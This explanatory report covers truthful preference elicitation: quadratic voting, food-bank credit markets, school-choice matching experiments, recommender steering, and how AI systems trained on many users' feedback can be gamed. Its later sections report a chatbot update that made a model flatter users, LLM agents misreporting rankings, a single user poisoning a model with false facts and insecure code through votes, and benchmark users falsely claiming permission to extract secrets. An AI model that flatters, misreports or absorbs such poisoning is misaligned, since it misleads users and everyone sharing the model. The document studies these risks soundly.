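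Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, get around this by measuring satisfaction as percentages, with labelers reporting how strongly they favour each answer. In one example, a labeler favours the first answer by 60 to 40, while everyone else favours the second by 80 to 20. The aggregation rule takes the lowest percentage for each answer, 20 and 40, and rescales them to 33 and 67. If the labeler instead claims to favour the first answer by about 87 to 13, the result becomes 60 to 40, which matches the labeler's true preference.

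Park and colleagues prove that, for rules arbitrarily close to this one, VCG-style charges make honest reporting the best strategy. They choose a measure of distance between a labeler's opinion and the result so that the rule minimises total dissatisfaction. The guarantee holds only if labelers' actual dissatisfaction is proportional to that distance. They suggest that governments could impose the charges through taxes, or that AI companies could build them into labelers' pay. Their experiments didn't test the charges.

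### Rationing strong claims

If the same people face many decisions, a system can limit how many strong claims each person makes instead of charging for them. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, illustrate this with two people who vote on a series of choices between *a* and *b*. On each choice, a person is equally likely to prefer *a* strongly, *a* mildly, *b* mildly or *b* strongly. A strong preference is worth 2 and a mild one is worth 1. If a single vote counted these strengths, both people would always claim a strong preference.

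With 40 decisions, the system can require each person to make each of the four claims exactly ten times. It then treats the claims as true and picks the option with the higher total. Anyone who reports a mild preference as strong has to report a strong one as mild in another decision, and so tends to get their way on decisions that matter less to them.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the results approach those of a system that knows everyone's true preferences. The amount a colluding group can gain also falls. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper but confirms that the share of false claims shrinks towards zero.

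The quota forces some lies when the number of serious decisions a person faces doesn't match it. Suppose each decision has a one-in-four chance of being serious for Chloe, and she may call only one in four serious. With four decisions in a month, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two are serious, and then she has to play down at least one. Over 100 decisions, the number of serious ones typically differs from 25 by only three or four.

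Setting the quota also requires knowing how often each person feels strongly, and the proof assumes that preferences are independent from one decision to the next. Someone who works nights may have a serious objection to every early meeting. A quota based on the average user would force them to report most of those objections as mild.

### Ten complaint points for a month

A points budget is a looser version of the same idea, because it doesn't fix how many claims of each strength people make. Suppose Chloe gets ten complaint points a month. This month she objects to two of the assistant's plans, an 8 a.m. call that would lower her utility by 6 and a restaurant that would lower it by 2. She doesn't know how the others will spend their points, but she expects each vote she casts to raise her chance of blocking a plan by the same amount.

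| | Harm to Chloe | No budget | One point per vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. call | 6 | Maximum complaint | 10 votes | 3 votes (9 points) |
| Restaurant | 2 | Maximum complaint | 0 votes | 1 vote (1 point) |

Without a budget, she reports the strongest possible dissatisfaction with both plans. If each vote uses one point, she spends all ten points on the call, because each vote there is worth three times as much to her. The assistant learns which plan she minds more, but not whether she minds the other.

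This is similar to storable votes, a scheme by the economist Alessandra Casella in which people can save votes from one decision for a later one. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite her finding that storable votes sometimes make some people better off, and no one worse off, than voting on each decision separately.

Quadratic voting makes each extra vote on the same decision more expensive. One vote costs 1 point, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Chloe's best choice is now three votes against the call and one against the restaurant, the same 3-to-1 ratio as the harms. If she exaggerated her dislike of the restaurant by casting two votes against each, the value of her votes would fall from $3 \times 6 + 1 \times 2 = 20$ to $2 \times 6 + 2 \times 2 = 16$.

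In general, if a vote improves a person's chance by $q$, the harm is $h$ and a point is worth $\lambda$ to them for other uses, they choose the number of votes $v$ that maximises

$$qhv - \lambda v^2$$

The best choice is $v = qh/2\lambda$, so a person's votes are proportional to the harm. Adding up votes then comes close to adding up utilities, but only if $q$ and $\lambda$ are the same for everyone.

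$\lambda$ will often differ between people with equal budgets. If Ben's only complaint this month is about the call's new time of 5 p.m., which would harm him by 2, he has nothing else to spend his points on, so he can cast three votes, as many as Chloe cast to avoid a harm of 6. We can learn from people's spending which of their own complaints matters most to them, but not that Chloe is having a worse month than Ben. Selling extra points would make this worse, because the wealthy could buy more influence.

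Chloe also has to predict what she will need for the rest of the month. If she spends nine points in the first week and the assistant later schedules a call during her child's hospital appointment, she can cast only one vote against it. If she saves her points for an emergency that never comes, she may as well spend them on something trivial before they expire on the last day. Letting people carry points over or borrow against next month reduces both problems, though someone who keeps borrowing may run out when they need help.

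Points can also make people understate their complaints. If Chloe knows that Fay hates early calls too, she may save her points and let Fay spend hers to block the plan. Friends can also agree to vote on each other's complaints. Fake accounts are especially useful under quadratic voting, because casting ten votes takes 100 points from one account but only ten points in total if ten accounts cast one vote each.

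### How food banks spend their shares

Feeding America, which distributes donated food to food banks across the United States, has run a credit market since 2005. According to Altmann's *Choice by Design*, food banks used to wait in a queue for an essentially random truckload, which they had a few hours to accept or refuse. They now bid for about 30 loads a day in a virtual currency called shares. They can also bid negative amounts, receiving shares for taking food that nobody wants.

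Food banks only have to decide whether cereal is worth the shares, without having to prove that they need it more than anyone else does. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes a bidder in Missouri who won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a bid for baby formula, which went for more than ten times as much.

The auctions aren't strategyproof. The winner pays its own bid, so a food bank has reason to bid less than a load is worth to it. But if it overstated its need, it would overpay and have less left for other food.

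Many directors feared that a market would favour the privileged over the needy, according to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*. Feeding America therefore gives more shares to food banks in poorer areas. Food banks with smaller allocations can borrow without interest, and small ones can bid together. Feeding America also redistributes spent shares every night. Because there are well over a hundred food banks, each gets back only a small part of what a rival spends, so driving up a rival's price brings little benefit.

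Altmann studied 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 and used the bids to estimate what each food bank needed. He then simulated the old queue with the same needs. He estimated that the market improved welfare as much as 32.7 percent more food would have, and that about 88 percent of food banks were better off and none was clearly worse off.

About 36 percent of the improvement came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48 percent came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. An assistant could similarly ask users about a whole month's plans at once, which would also leave them less to predict.

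Some of the market's success depends on conditions that a shared assistant lacks. Each load goes to one food bank, so a food bank can't leave the bidding to others and still benefit. Food banks are also known organisations that can't easily open a second account, and their staff bid often enough to learn what loads sell for.

Feeding America bases each food bank's budget on poverty in its area, which bids can't change. An assistant could likewise give more points to users with greater needs, but it usually has no independent measure of need. If it relied on what users said, they could exaggerate their needs to get a bigger budget instead of exaggerating each complaint.

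## Do people report honestly in school choice and matching markets?

School districts, universities and hospitals often have to allocate places that many people want, and they usually can't charge for them or ration them with credits, so they ask applicants to rank the places. Some of these markets use rules that reward false rankings, and others use strategyproof rules, under which honesty is the best strategy. Researchers can therefore compare how people behave under each. Most people misreport when the rules reward it. Misreporting is less common under strategyproof rules but doesn't disappear, even among well-educated people with careers at stake.

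### Three students and three schools

Suppose Gina, Hugo and Iris are applying to three schools, North, South and West, which have one seat each. North gives priority to Hugo, then Gina, then Iris. South gives priority to Gina, then Iris, then Hugo. Gina and Hugo prefer North, then South, then West. Iris prefers South, then North, then West.

Under the Boston mechanism, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first and permanently assigns them seats in order of priority. Schools with seats left then consider second choices, and so on. If all three students are honest, Hugo gets North and Iris gets South in the first round. Gina has the highest priority at South, but South is full before second choices are considered, so she ends up at West.

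Deferred acceptance also starts with everyone's first choice, but the schools accept students only provisionally. A rejected student applies to the next school on their list, and that school compares them with the students it has already accepted. It keeps those with the highest priority, even if this means rejecting someone it accepted earlier. The process stops when no school rejects anyone.

| | Gina | Hugo | Iris |
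|---|---|---|---|
| True ranking | North, South, West | North, South, West | South, North, West |
| Boston, everyone honest | West | North | South |
| Boston, Gina ranks South first | South | North | West |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | South | North | West |
| Deferred acceptance, Gina ranks South first | South | North | West |

Gina gains under the Boston mechanism by pretending that South is her favourite. Her lie moves Iris, who is honest throughout, from her first choice to her last.

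Gina has no reason to lie under deferred acceptance. When she is honest, she applies to North, loses to Hugo and then applies to South, which drops Iris to admit her. She has the same priority at South whether she applies there first or second. She can't get into North whatever list she submits, because Hugo wants it and has priority. Iris can't gain by lying either, since Hugo is ahead of her at North and Gina is ahead of her at South. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof in general for the side that applies, though the side that receives applications can sometimes gain by misreporting.

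### What people do when lying pays

Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, compared these mechanisms in an experiment at the University of Michigan. In each session, 36 people competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Participants had priority at their own district's school, and the experiment simulated preferences by paying them more for some schools than others. They knew only their own payoffs and decided once, without practice. In one version, nearly everyone's favourite was one of two small schools, while in the other the payoffs were random. Each mechanism had 72 participants per version.

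| | Boston | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest lists, similar favourites | 13.9% | 72.2% |
| Honest lists, random payoffs | 27.8% | 55.6% |
| Got the school they ranked first | 70.8% | 51.4% |
| Got their true favourite | 28.5% | 35.4% |

Most of the false lists under the Boston mechanism resembled Gina's. In the version with similar favourites, about three-quarters of participants ranked their district school higher than it stood in their true preferences. In both versions, people whose favourite was one of the small schools were less likely to be honest, which makes sense because those seats were the hardest to get.

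Under the Boston mechanism, only 29 percent of participants got their true favourite school, although 71 percent got the school they ranked first. Judging by people's reports therefore makes it look like the better mechanism. Chen and Sönmez point out that Cookson's evaluation of the schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a version of the mechanism, relied on the share of students who got their stated first choice. A developer who measures an assistant's success by the preferences users report could make the same mistake.

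### Honest families lose to strategic ones

If Gina is honest under the Boston mechanism, she loses a seat to Iris despite having higher priority for it. In 2008, the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed the mechanism when some families rank schools honestly and others strategically. The honest families lose out because their priority at a school helps them little unless they rank it first.

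Parents could get advice on how to rank schools strategically, but some of it conflicted. Chen and Sönmez quote the Minneapolis placement office, which told parents to put their true favourite first and be realistic with their other two choices. A newspaper in St. Petersburg, Florida, advised parents to be realistic with their first choice too.

Boston's school committee voted in 2005 to replace the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance. According to *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, the main argument for deferred acceptance is that honesty shouldn't harm participants. In a separate paper, Pathak and Sönmez note that England outlawed the Boston mechanism in 2007, and that Chicago replaced a mechanism at least as easy to manipulate as any plausible alternative.

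Evidence from real families comes from Wake County, North Carolina, whose school district was the 15th largest in the United States and used a Boston-type mechanism (*uneven playing fields in school choice*, 2018). In *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms* (2018), Dur, Hammond and Morrill used a proxy for strategic behaviour to separate students who ranked schools sincerely from those who manipulated their lists. The strategic students were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get into a school they preferred. Strategic families may also differ in other ways, such as how much time they have to research schools, so their lists may not explain the whole gap.

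Families also differ in how much risk they can take when ranking schools. Akbarpour et al. (2022) show in a school choice model that students always prefer manipulable mechanisms to strategyproof ones if and only if they have an outside option. A family that could pay for a private school can safely rank the most popular public school first. Families without that option have more reason to rank a safer school first, which reduces competition for the popular one.

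### Applicants who turned down free money

Lists submitted under a strategyproof rule don't normally show whether people were honest, because nobody else knows what they truly want. Admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel are an exception. Universities there adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014, and some offered the same place both with and without a scholarship. Applicants ranked the two as separate options.

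The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and nobody at the universities would see the rankings, so almost every applicant should have preferred the funded place. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered a funded one. In 137 of them (19.5 percent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one.

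These applicants had two weeks to submit their lists, which could be as long as they liked. Every email from the matching system or the departments advised them to be honest. The true rate of misreporting was probably higher than 19.5 percent, because this method can't detect other false rankings, such as putting a less preferred programme first.

Between 3 and 10 applicants lost a scholarship because they misreported their preferences, and each lost at least about $2,000 a year. The number is small partly because few of those who misreported would have won a scholarship with an honest list. Applicants whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely as others to misreport.

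### American doctors and Mexican teenagers

In the United States, a version of deferred acceptance assigns medical graduates to hospitals for their specialist training. It isn't perfectly strategyproof, but in simulations using five years of data, at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants each year could have gained by misreporting their preferences.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools after they had submitted their lists but before they learned the results. About 17 percent said their list differed from their true preferences, but only 5 percent said they did so for strategic reasons. Most of the others mentioned family or location and may have thought of their "true preferences" as their academic ones, so the 5 percent figure is better evidence of misunderstanding. Misreporting for strategic reasons was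 more common among men, students with weaker academic records and those applying to more competitive specialties.

Surveys like this probably miss many false lists. Hassidim and colleagues compared Israeli applicants' answers in a telephone survey with the lists they had submitted. Of the 53 respondents who had put an unfunded place above a funded one or left out the funded one, only 29 admitted it.

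A survey of 140 third-year students at one American medical school found a much higher figure. In *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020), 63 percent said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their lists at least moderately. But these students had not yet submitted a real list, and a student can take their chances into account without necessarily misreporting which hospitals they prefer.

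Teenagers in Mexico City may also leave schools they want off their lists. Students there choose public high schools in order of their entrance exam scores, but they must submit their rankings before taking the exam. In a field experiment by Bobba and Frisancho, which Hassidim and colleagues discuss, some students took a mock exam and learned their score before ranking schools. Among students who had underestimated themselves, the share of academic schools on their lists was 18 percent higher for those who learned their score than for those who didn't.

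Bobba and Frisancho think these students changed their minds about which schools would suit them. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that the students had wanted the academic schools all along but left them out because they expected to be rejected. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because students learned about both their ability and their chances of admission from the same score.

### Why people misreport when they can't gain

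An applicant who is certain not to win a scholarship loses nothing by leaving it off the list, and saves a little effort. But this can't explain why 73 of the Israeli lists ranked the unfunded place above the funded one. Technical mistakes don't seem to explain it either, since fewer than 4 percent of the misreporting applicants who answered the survey mentioned a technical problem.

Distrust is a more plausible explanation in some places. Hassidim and colleagues quote a study of school choice in Denver and New Orleans, which found that many parents had heard the official advice to rank schools honestly, but few trusted it. Instead, they followed their own theories of how the system worked. In Israel, only three applicants gave distrust or misunderstanding as their reason for putting an unfunded place first or listing it alone, though others may have misunderstood the rules without knowing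 it.

The Israeli applicants most often said that their chances were slim or that they were trying to improve them. They may have believed that asking for a scholarship would make a programme less likely to accept them. That belief would be reasonable in an ordinary negotiation, where asking for more can lead to losing the offer, but it was wrong here.

A laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li supports the idea that low expectations lead to false rankings. Groups of four ranked four cash prizes, worth up to $1.25 each, and received them in order of a random priority score. Everyone knew their own score before submitting a list. The only sensible list ranked the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29 percent of the 720 lists used a different order.

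Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the same person was about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with the lowest score than with the highest. Because the scores were random, differences in ability can't explain this. A person with the lowest score usually gets whatever is left, so some of these mistakes cost nothing. But people who misreported lost an average of 21 cents as a result, about a third of what participants earned in a typical round.

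Some people also stay honest when they could gain by lying. Castillo and Dianat, in *Truncation Strategies in Two-Sided Matching Markets*, studied the receiving side of deferred acceptance, where people can sometimes get a better match by cutting less preferred partners from the end of their list, but cutting too many may leave them unmatched. Participants knew everyone's preferences, and a computer reported the applicants' preferences truthfully.

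Participants reported their full ranking in 56 percent of 920 lists. They shortened their lists less often when doing so was risky, but no more often when it would have benefited them. A high rate of honest reports doesn't show that people understand a rule's incentives, because some may just be avoiding risk.

### Making honesty easier to recognise

Li's remedy is a standard called obvious strategyproofness. It requires that, at any point where a person could first lie, the worst result they could still get by being honest is at least as good as the best they could get by lying. This is much stricter than Psomas and Verma's test for obvious manipulability, which compares the worst result of lying with the worst result of honesty, and the best with the best.

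The prize experiment fails this standard when people submit lists. If the prizes are $0, $0.25, $0.75 and $1.25, someone who submits an honest list could get $0 because the other three choose first, while someone who ranks $0.75 first could get $0.75. To see that honesty is still best, people have to compare the two lists in each possible case.

If people pick prizes in turn instead, the best choice is obvious. Someone who sees that $0.25 and $0.75 are left can just take the $0.75. In Li's experiment, groups that picked in turn made far fewer mistakes than groups that submitted lists, even though the two procedures give honest people the same prizes. An assistant that divides shifts among a team could likewise ask each person in turn to choose from the remaining shifts, instead of collecting everyone's rankings at once.

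Schools can't always use this approach. If Gina, Hugo and Iris picked in a single fixed order, the schools couldn't always respect both Hugo's priority at North and Gina's at South. Hassidim and colleagues cite a proof by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski that no procedure that is obviously strategyproof for applicants can produce the results of deferred acceptance in general.

Another option is a strategyproof rule that people find easier to understand, but it isn't clear which rule that is. Under top trading cycles, students in effect swap priorities. In the version of Chen and Sönmez's experiment where participants had similar favourites, 50 percent were honest under this rule, compared with 72 percent under deferred acceptance. *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016) repeated that version with participants who knew everyone's preferences, and found more honesty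 under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance.

Clearer descriptions may help too, but the evidence from these markets is thin. Israeli applicants who hadn't read the FAQ were more likely to rank an unfunded place above a funded one. This doesn't prove that the FAQ worked, because careful people may be more likely both to read it and to rank places correctly. The researchers who interviewed parents in Denver and New Orleans suggested letting families run mock lotteries to see what different rankings would do.

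### When language models submit the rankings

People who struggle with these rules could ask an AI agent to fill in their rankings. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested how such agents behave, using two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent received its true ranking, everyone else's preferences and a description of the rule, then submitted a list.

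The researchers ran five mechanisms with five sets of preferences in three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and repeated every combination 100 times with each model. For deferred acceptance and a modified version of it, they copied the instructions from Cerrone and colleagues' earlier experiment with people. The modified version can give some applicants a better place without harming the others, but it isn't strategyproof.

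| Share of honest lists | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Modified deferred acceptance | 87% | About 70% |
| Picking in random order, using lists | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows cover two sets of preferences that both experiments used, where participants could gain by lying under the modified rule. The last row is a looser comparison because the figures for people come from studies with different instructions. The agents were more honest under the strategyproof rule, as the theory would predict, while people were more honest under the modified one.

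Under the Boston mechanism, the agents frequently misreported their preferences. In the cases that Hoshino and colleagues examined more closely, agents that misreported often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. People tend to be less skilled at misreporting. Hoshino and colleagues describe an experiment by Featherstone and Niederle in which many participants submitted false lists under the Boston mechanism but failed to find the best ones, even after repeated practice.

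If only some families used such agents, the Boston mechanism would probably become even less fair to honest families. Deferred acceptance would protect honest families from the agents' tactics, and an agent could also keep its user from lying pointlessly. But the agents weren't reliably honest under every strategyproof rule. Gemini's honesty rate under top trading cycles was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, and GPT-5.2 was less honest in the job market than in the other two settings, even though the rules were the same. Under the modified version of deferred acceptance, the agents often made themselves worse off by lying.

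Some of the agents' success may also come from recognising textbook rules. In their reasoning, agents named mechanisms and the best strategies for them, though the prompts gave neither. The agents might do worse under a new rule that a company designed for its own assistant. The markets were also tiny, and full information about the others' preferences made profitable lies easier to find than in a real school district.

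An agent in this experiment counted as honest if it submitted the ranking it was given. A real user would first have to tell the agent what they want, and could lie then. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents would refuse to pass on their users' exaggerations.

### Rankings don't show how strongly people feel

A student who ranks schools can put them in the wrong order but can't overstate how much they prefer one to another. That kind of exaggeration is possible when users score options for an assistant, since they can call a mild inconvenience unbearable. We therefore can't use the rates of misreporting in these markets to estimate how many people would exaggerate their dissatisfaction if a system asked for scores.

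Deferred acceptance gives each student a separate place, and students care only about their own. An assistant can't use it to choose one restaurant or meeting time for a whole group, because everyone shares the result. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to shared choices like these, and asking for rankings instead of scores doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

Leaving out strength of feeling has a cost, even when everyone is honest. Suppose Gina, Hugo and Iris now all rank the schools in the same order, and a lottery decides their priority. Their utilities are as follows:

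| | North | South | West | Expected utility, deferred acceptance | Expected utility, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hugo | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Iris | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.3 | 9 |

Under deferred acceptance, Gina, Hugo and Iris submit identical lists, and each student has a one-in-three chance at each school. Under the Boston mechanism, Iris does best by ranking South first, which guarantees her a place she likes almost as much as North. Gina and Hugo then each have a 50 percent chance of getting into North, so all three are better off. Hoshino and colleagues note that earlier work found this kind of improvement when students know enough about each other to choose the best strategy.

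Iris's list is false, but it shows that she minds missing North less than the others do. This signal is credible because she gives up her chance of North by submitting the list. Points budgets use the same principle, but a complaint doesn't provide this information when the user gives up nothing by making it.

People who make mistakes under strategyproof rules also tend to understate what they want rather than exaggerate it. Israeli applicants who expected to be turned down asked for less than they wanted. Users who expect the group to overrule them might similarly say a plan is fine when it isn't. If so, an assistant that looked only for exaggerated complaints would miss these users, and a worst-off rule would fail to protect them because their scores would be too high.

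## Do users and their AI agents already game AI systems that learn from many people?

People change their behaviour to steer recommender systems, the programs that choose songs, videos and posts for them. Some do it to change what other people see. For chatbots and AI agents, the evidence comes mostly from tests. In one test, a single user's votes changed a model for everyone, and in another, a language model overstated its confidence to win work. No published field study appears to have measured how often users overstate their unhappiness to a shared assistant.

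### Likes on a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what listeners did.

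The groups differed only in their instructions. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half heard that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, some learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information.

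People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but that wouldn't explain why those who had heard about listening time gave three fewer ratings than those who had heard nothing, since their instructions didn't mention ratings.

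The experiment shows that people adapt to what they think a system tracks, but it doesn't show that they lie to it. Someone who rates more songs may be rating them all honestly. A survey after the experiment gives clearer evidence of false signals. It asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

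About 47 percent of the answers described this kind of steering on real platforms, 28 percent didn't, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times, and the 47 percent is an average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

Some steering also makes the system's picture of a user more accurate. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who spend a long time on things they don't really want. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. She listens for 20 minutes if she starts a calm song, but for 40 if she starts one by a favourite singer who distracts her. A system that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she turns down his songs more than half the time. She gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses, so refusing is worthwhile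 only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who don't look that far ahead end up with what suits the system.

### Overrating books to help other readers

Cen and colleagues' participants mostly described trying to steer their own feeds. But many recommenders infer one person's taste from other people's ratings, so a false rating can also change other people's recommendations. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

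Some users who game these systems may have had generous motives. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups in other people's feeds. These users overstate how much they like something so that others will see it. In most models of strategic voting, people lie only to get what they want for themselves.

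Fedorova and colleagues study how such a campaign could work when a recommender picks up only the strongest patterns in its ratings. Suppose eight mainstream readers would honestly rate a popular book 5 and a niche book 0, while two other readers would do the reverse. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which grows with the number of people who share the pattern and how highly they rate. The mainstream pattern has a strength of 14.1 and the niche pattern 7.1. If the recommender ignores any pattern weaker than 8, it misses the two readers' preference for the niche book and offers them the popular one.

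Now suppose four of the mainstream readers agree to overrate the niche book:

| Rating the four give the niche book | Strength of the weaker pattern | Book the two niche readers get | Book the four get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 7.1 | Popular | Popular |
| 3 | 7.8 | Popular | Popular |
| 4 | 8.1 | Niche | Popular |
| 6 | 8.8 | Niche | Niche |

A rating of 4 gets the two readers the book they want without making the four worse off. A rating of 3 is too low to work, and a rating of 6 makes the recommender act as if the four preferred the niche book. The plan also fails if all eight mainstream readers give a rating of 4. Nearly everyone then seems to like both books, so too little distinguishes the two niche readers, and the weaker pattern's strength falls to 5.3.

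Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a campaign like this improves some people's recommendations without making anyone else's worse. The platform can benefit too, because its recommendations become more accurate and people interact with more content. It may therefore have little reason to stop this kind of misreporting.

They also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend books based on readers' histories. They then retrained it after altering the histories of 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, as if those readers had promoted ten niche titles. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. No real readers took part, so the simulation shows what coordination could achieve but not how often it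 happens. They suggest the same kind of model could help researchers study coordinated negative reviews, which are closer to exaggerated dissatisfaction.

### What thumbs-up ratings taught chatbots

Users' ratings have probably already helped make ChatGPT worse for everyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

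This can happen without any gaming, because users who honestly enjoy flattery will reward it. The episode is still relevant to exaggeration because of how OpenAI's checks failed to stop the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. A company that trains a model on users' ratings and then checks it with similar ratings could miss deliberate exaggeration in the same way.

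Meta found further problems with ratings when it developed AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model. The team trained separate programs to predict how users would react to an answer, for example whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They concluded that these programs were unsuitable as a direct training target, for several reasons:

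- Users often gave no rating to a clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learned to favour flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. The predictor could therefore score an answer by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer's quality.
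- The predictor paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

These problems can arise even when users are honest. They don't cancel out across a large group as independent careless mistakes do, because many users behave in the same way. Nie and colleagues still used the predictions to help choose training examples, but they relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. This gives ordinary users' ratings less influence, whatever the users' reasons for giving them.

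*LLM Hypnosis* shows that a single ordinary user can also deliberately manipulate a model that learns from upvotes and downvotes, causing lasting changes that affect everyone who uses it. In the tests, the manipulated models learned invented facts and false financial news, and became more likely to write insecure code. Their general abilities didn't decline, so a developer who checked only those would miss the manipulation.

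Researchers carried out these attacks themselves rather than finding them in a commercial chatbot, and the attacks resemble sabotage more than exaggeration. But they weaken the argument that large systems are protected because, in theory, each person's influence on an average shrinks as the group grows. One person's votes may still noticeably influence a trained model.

### How 26 models handle several users at once

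When a shared assistant just reads everyone's messages, whether exaggeration works depends on how the model responds to it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three tasks. In the first, the model gets conflicting instructions from people with different levels of authority, such as a chief executive and an engineer, and has to decide which to accept and carry out. In the second, it guards confidential information, such as salaries, while answering people who are allowed to see it. In the third, it schedules a meeting by asking people when they are available.

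The table shows the four models from different developers with the highest averages, and the model with the lowest average. All scores are out of 100.

| | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorised users | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
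| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

Conflict between users made nearly every model less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2 percent of the time when users agreed and 86.8 percent when they didn't. Scheduling was the hardest task, and even the best model failed in a fifth of cases. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2 percent of the time when people disclosed all of their availability and 75.0 percent when they disclosed only part of it.

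The second task comes closest to testing false reports, because some of the simulated users falsely claimed permission or played a role to get the secrets. Protection also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This suggests persistence might sometimes work, but the test measured leaks of information, not giving in to complaints.

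Muses-Bench's rules fix in advance who has priority, and its scheduling task treats people's stated availability as true, so it doesn't test whether a model weighs people's preferences well. Because another language model played the users in the second and third tasks, the results also don't show how real colleagues would behave.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour assertive wording. This is still a conjecture, because none of the three tasks compares assertive and mild versions of the same request.

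### Does an angrier message win more?

No published experiment seems to directly test whether expressing stronger emotion gets a user more from a model that serves several people. A simple test would give the model the same conflict twice, with one user complaining mildly the first time and angrily the second, and see whether the decision changed. Existing experiments come close in different ways.

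*FairFund-Bench* (2026) has language models divide $10,000 among competing requests for aid. The models gave more to people whose hardship had outside causes than to people who seemed to have caused their own problems. In one set of tests, the median gap across models was $165. The gap rose to $280 when the models were told to prioritize people who would benefit most from the money, and to $381 when they were told to prioritize the most deserving. Requests with a story of redemption also got a bonus, which rose from $100 to $433 under the first instruction and $467 under the second.

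A person who knew this could gain by changing how they explained their need. Telling the model to focus on who would benefit most even increased this opportunity. But *FairFund-Bench* varies the causes people give for their hardship, which can be relevant information, and not how strongly they complain. It therefore doesn't show that a model would give more to someone who called the same hardship unbearable.

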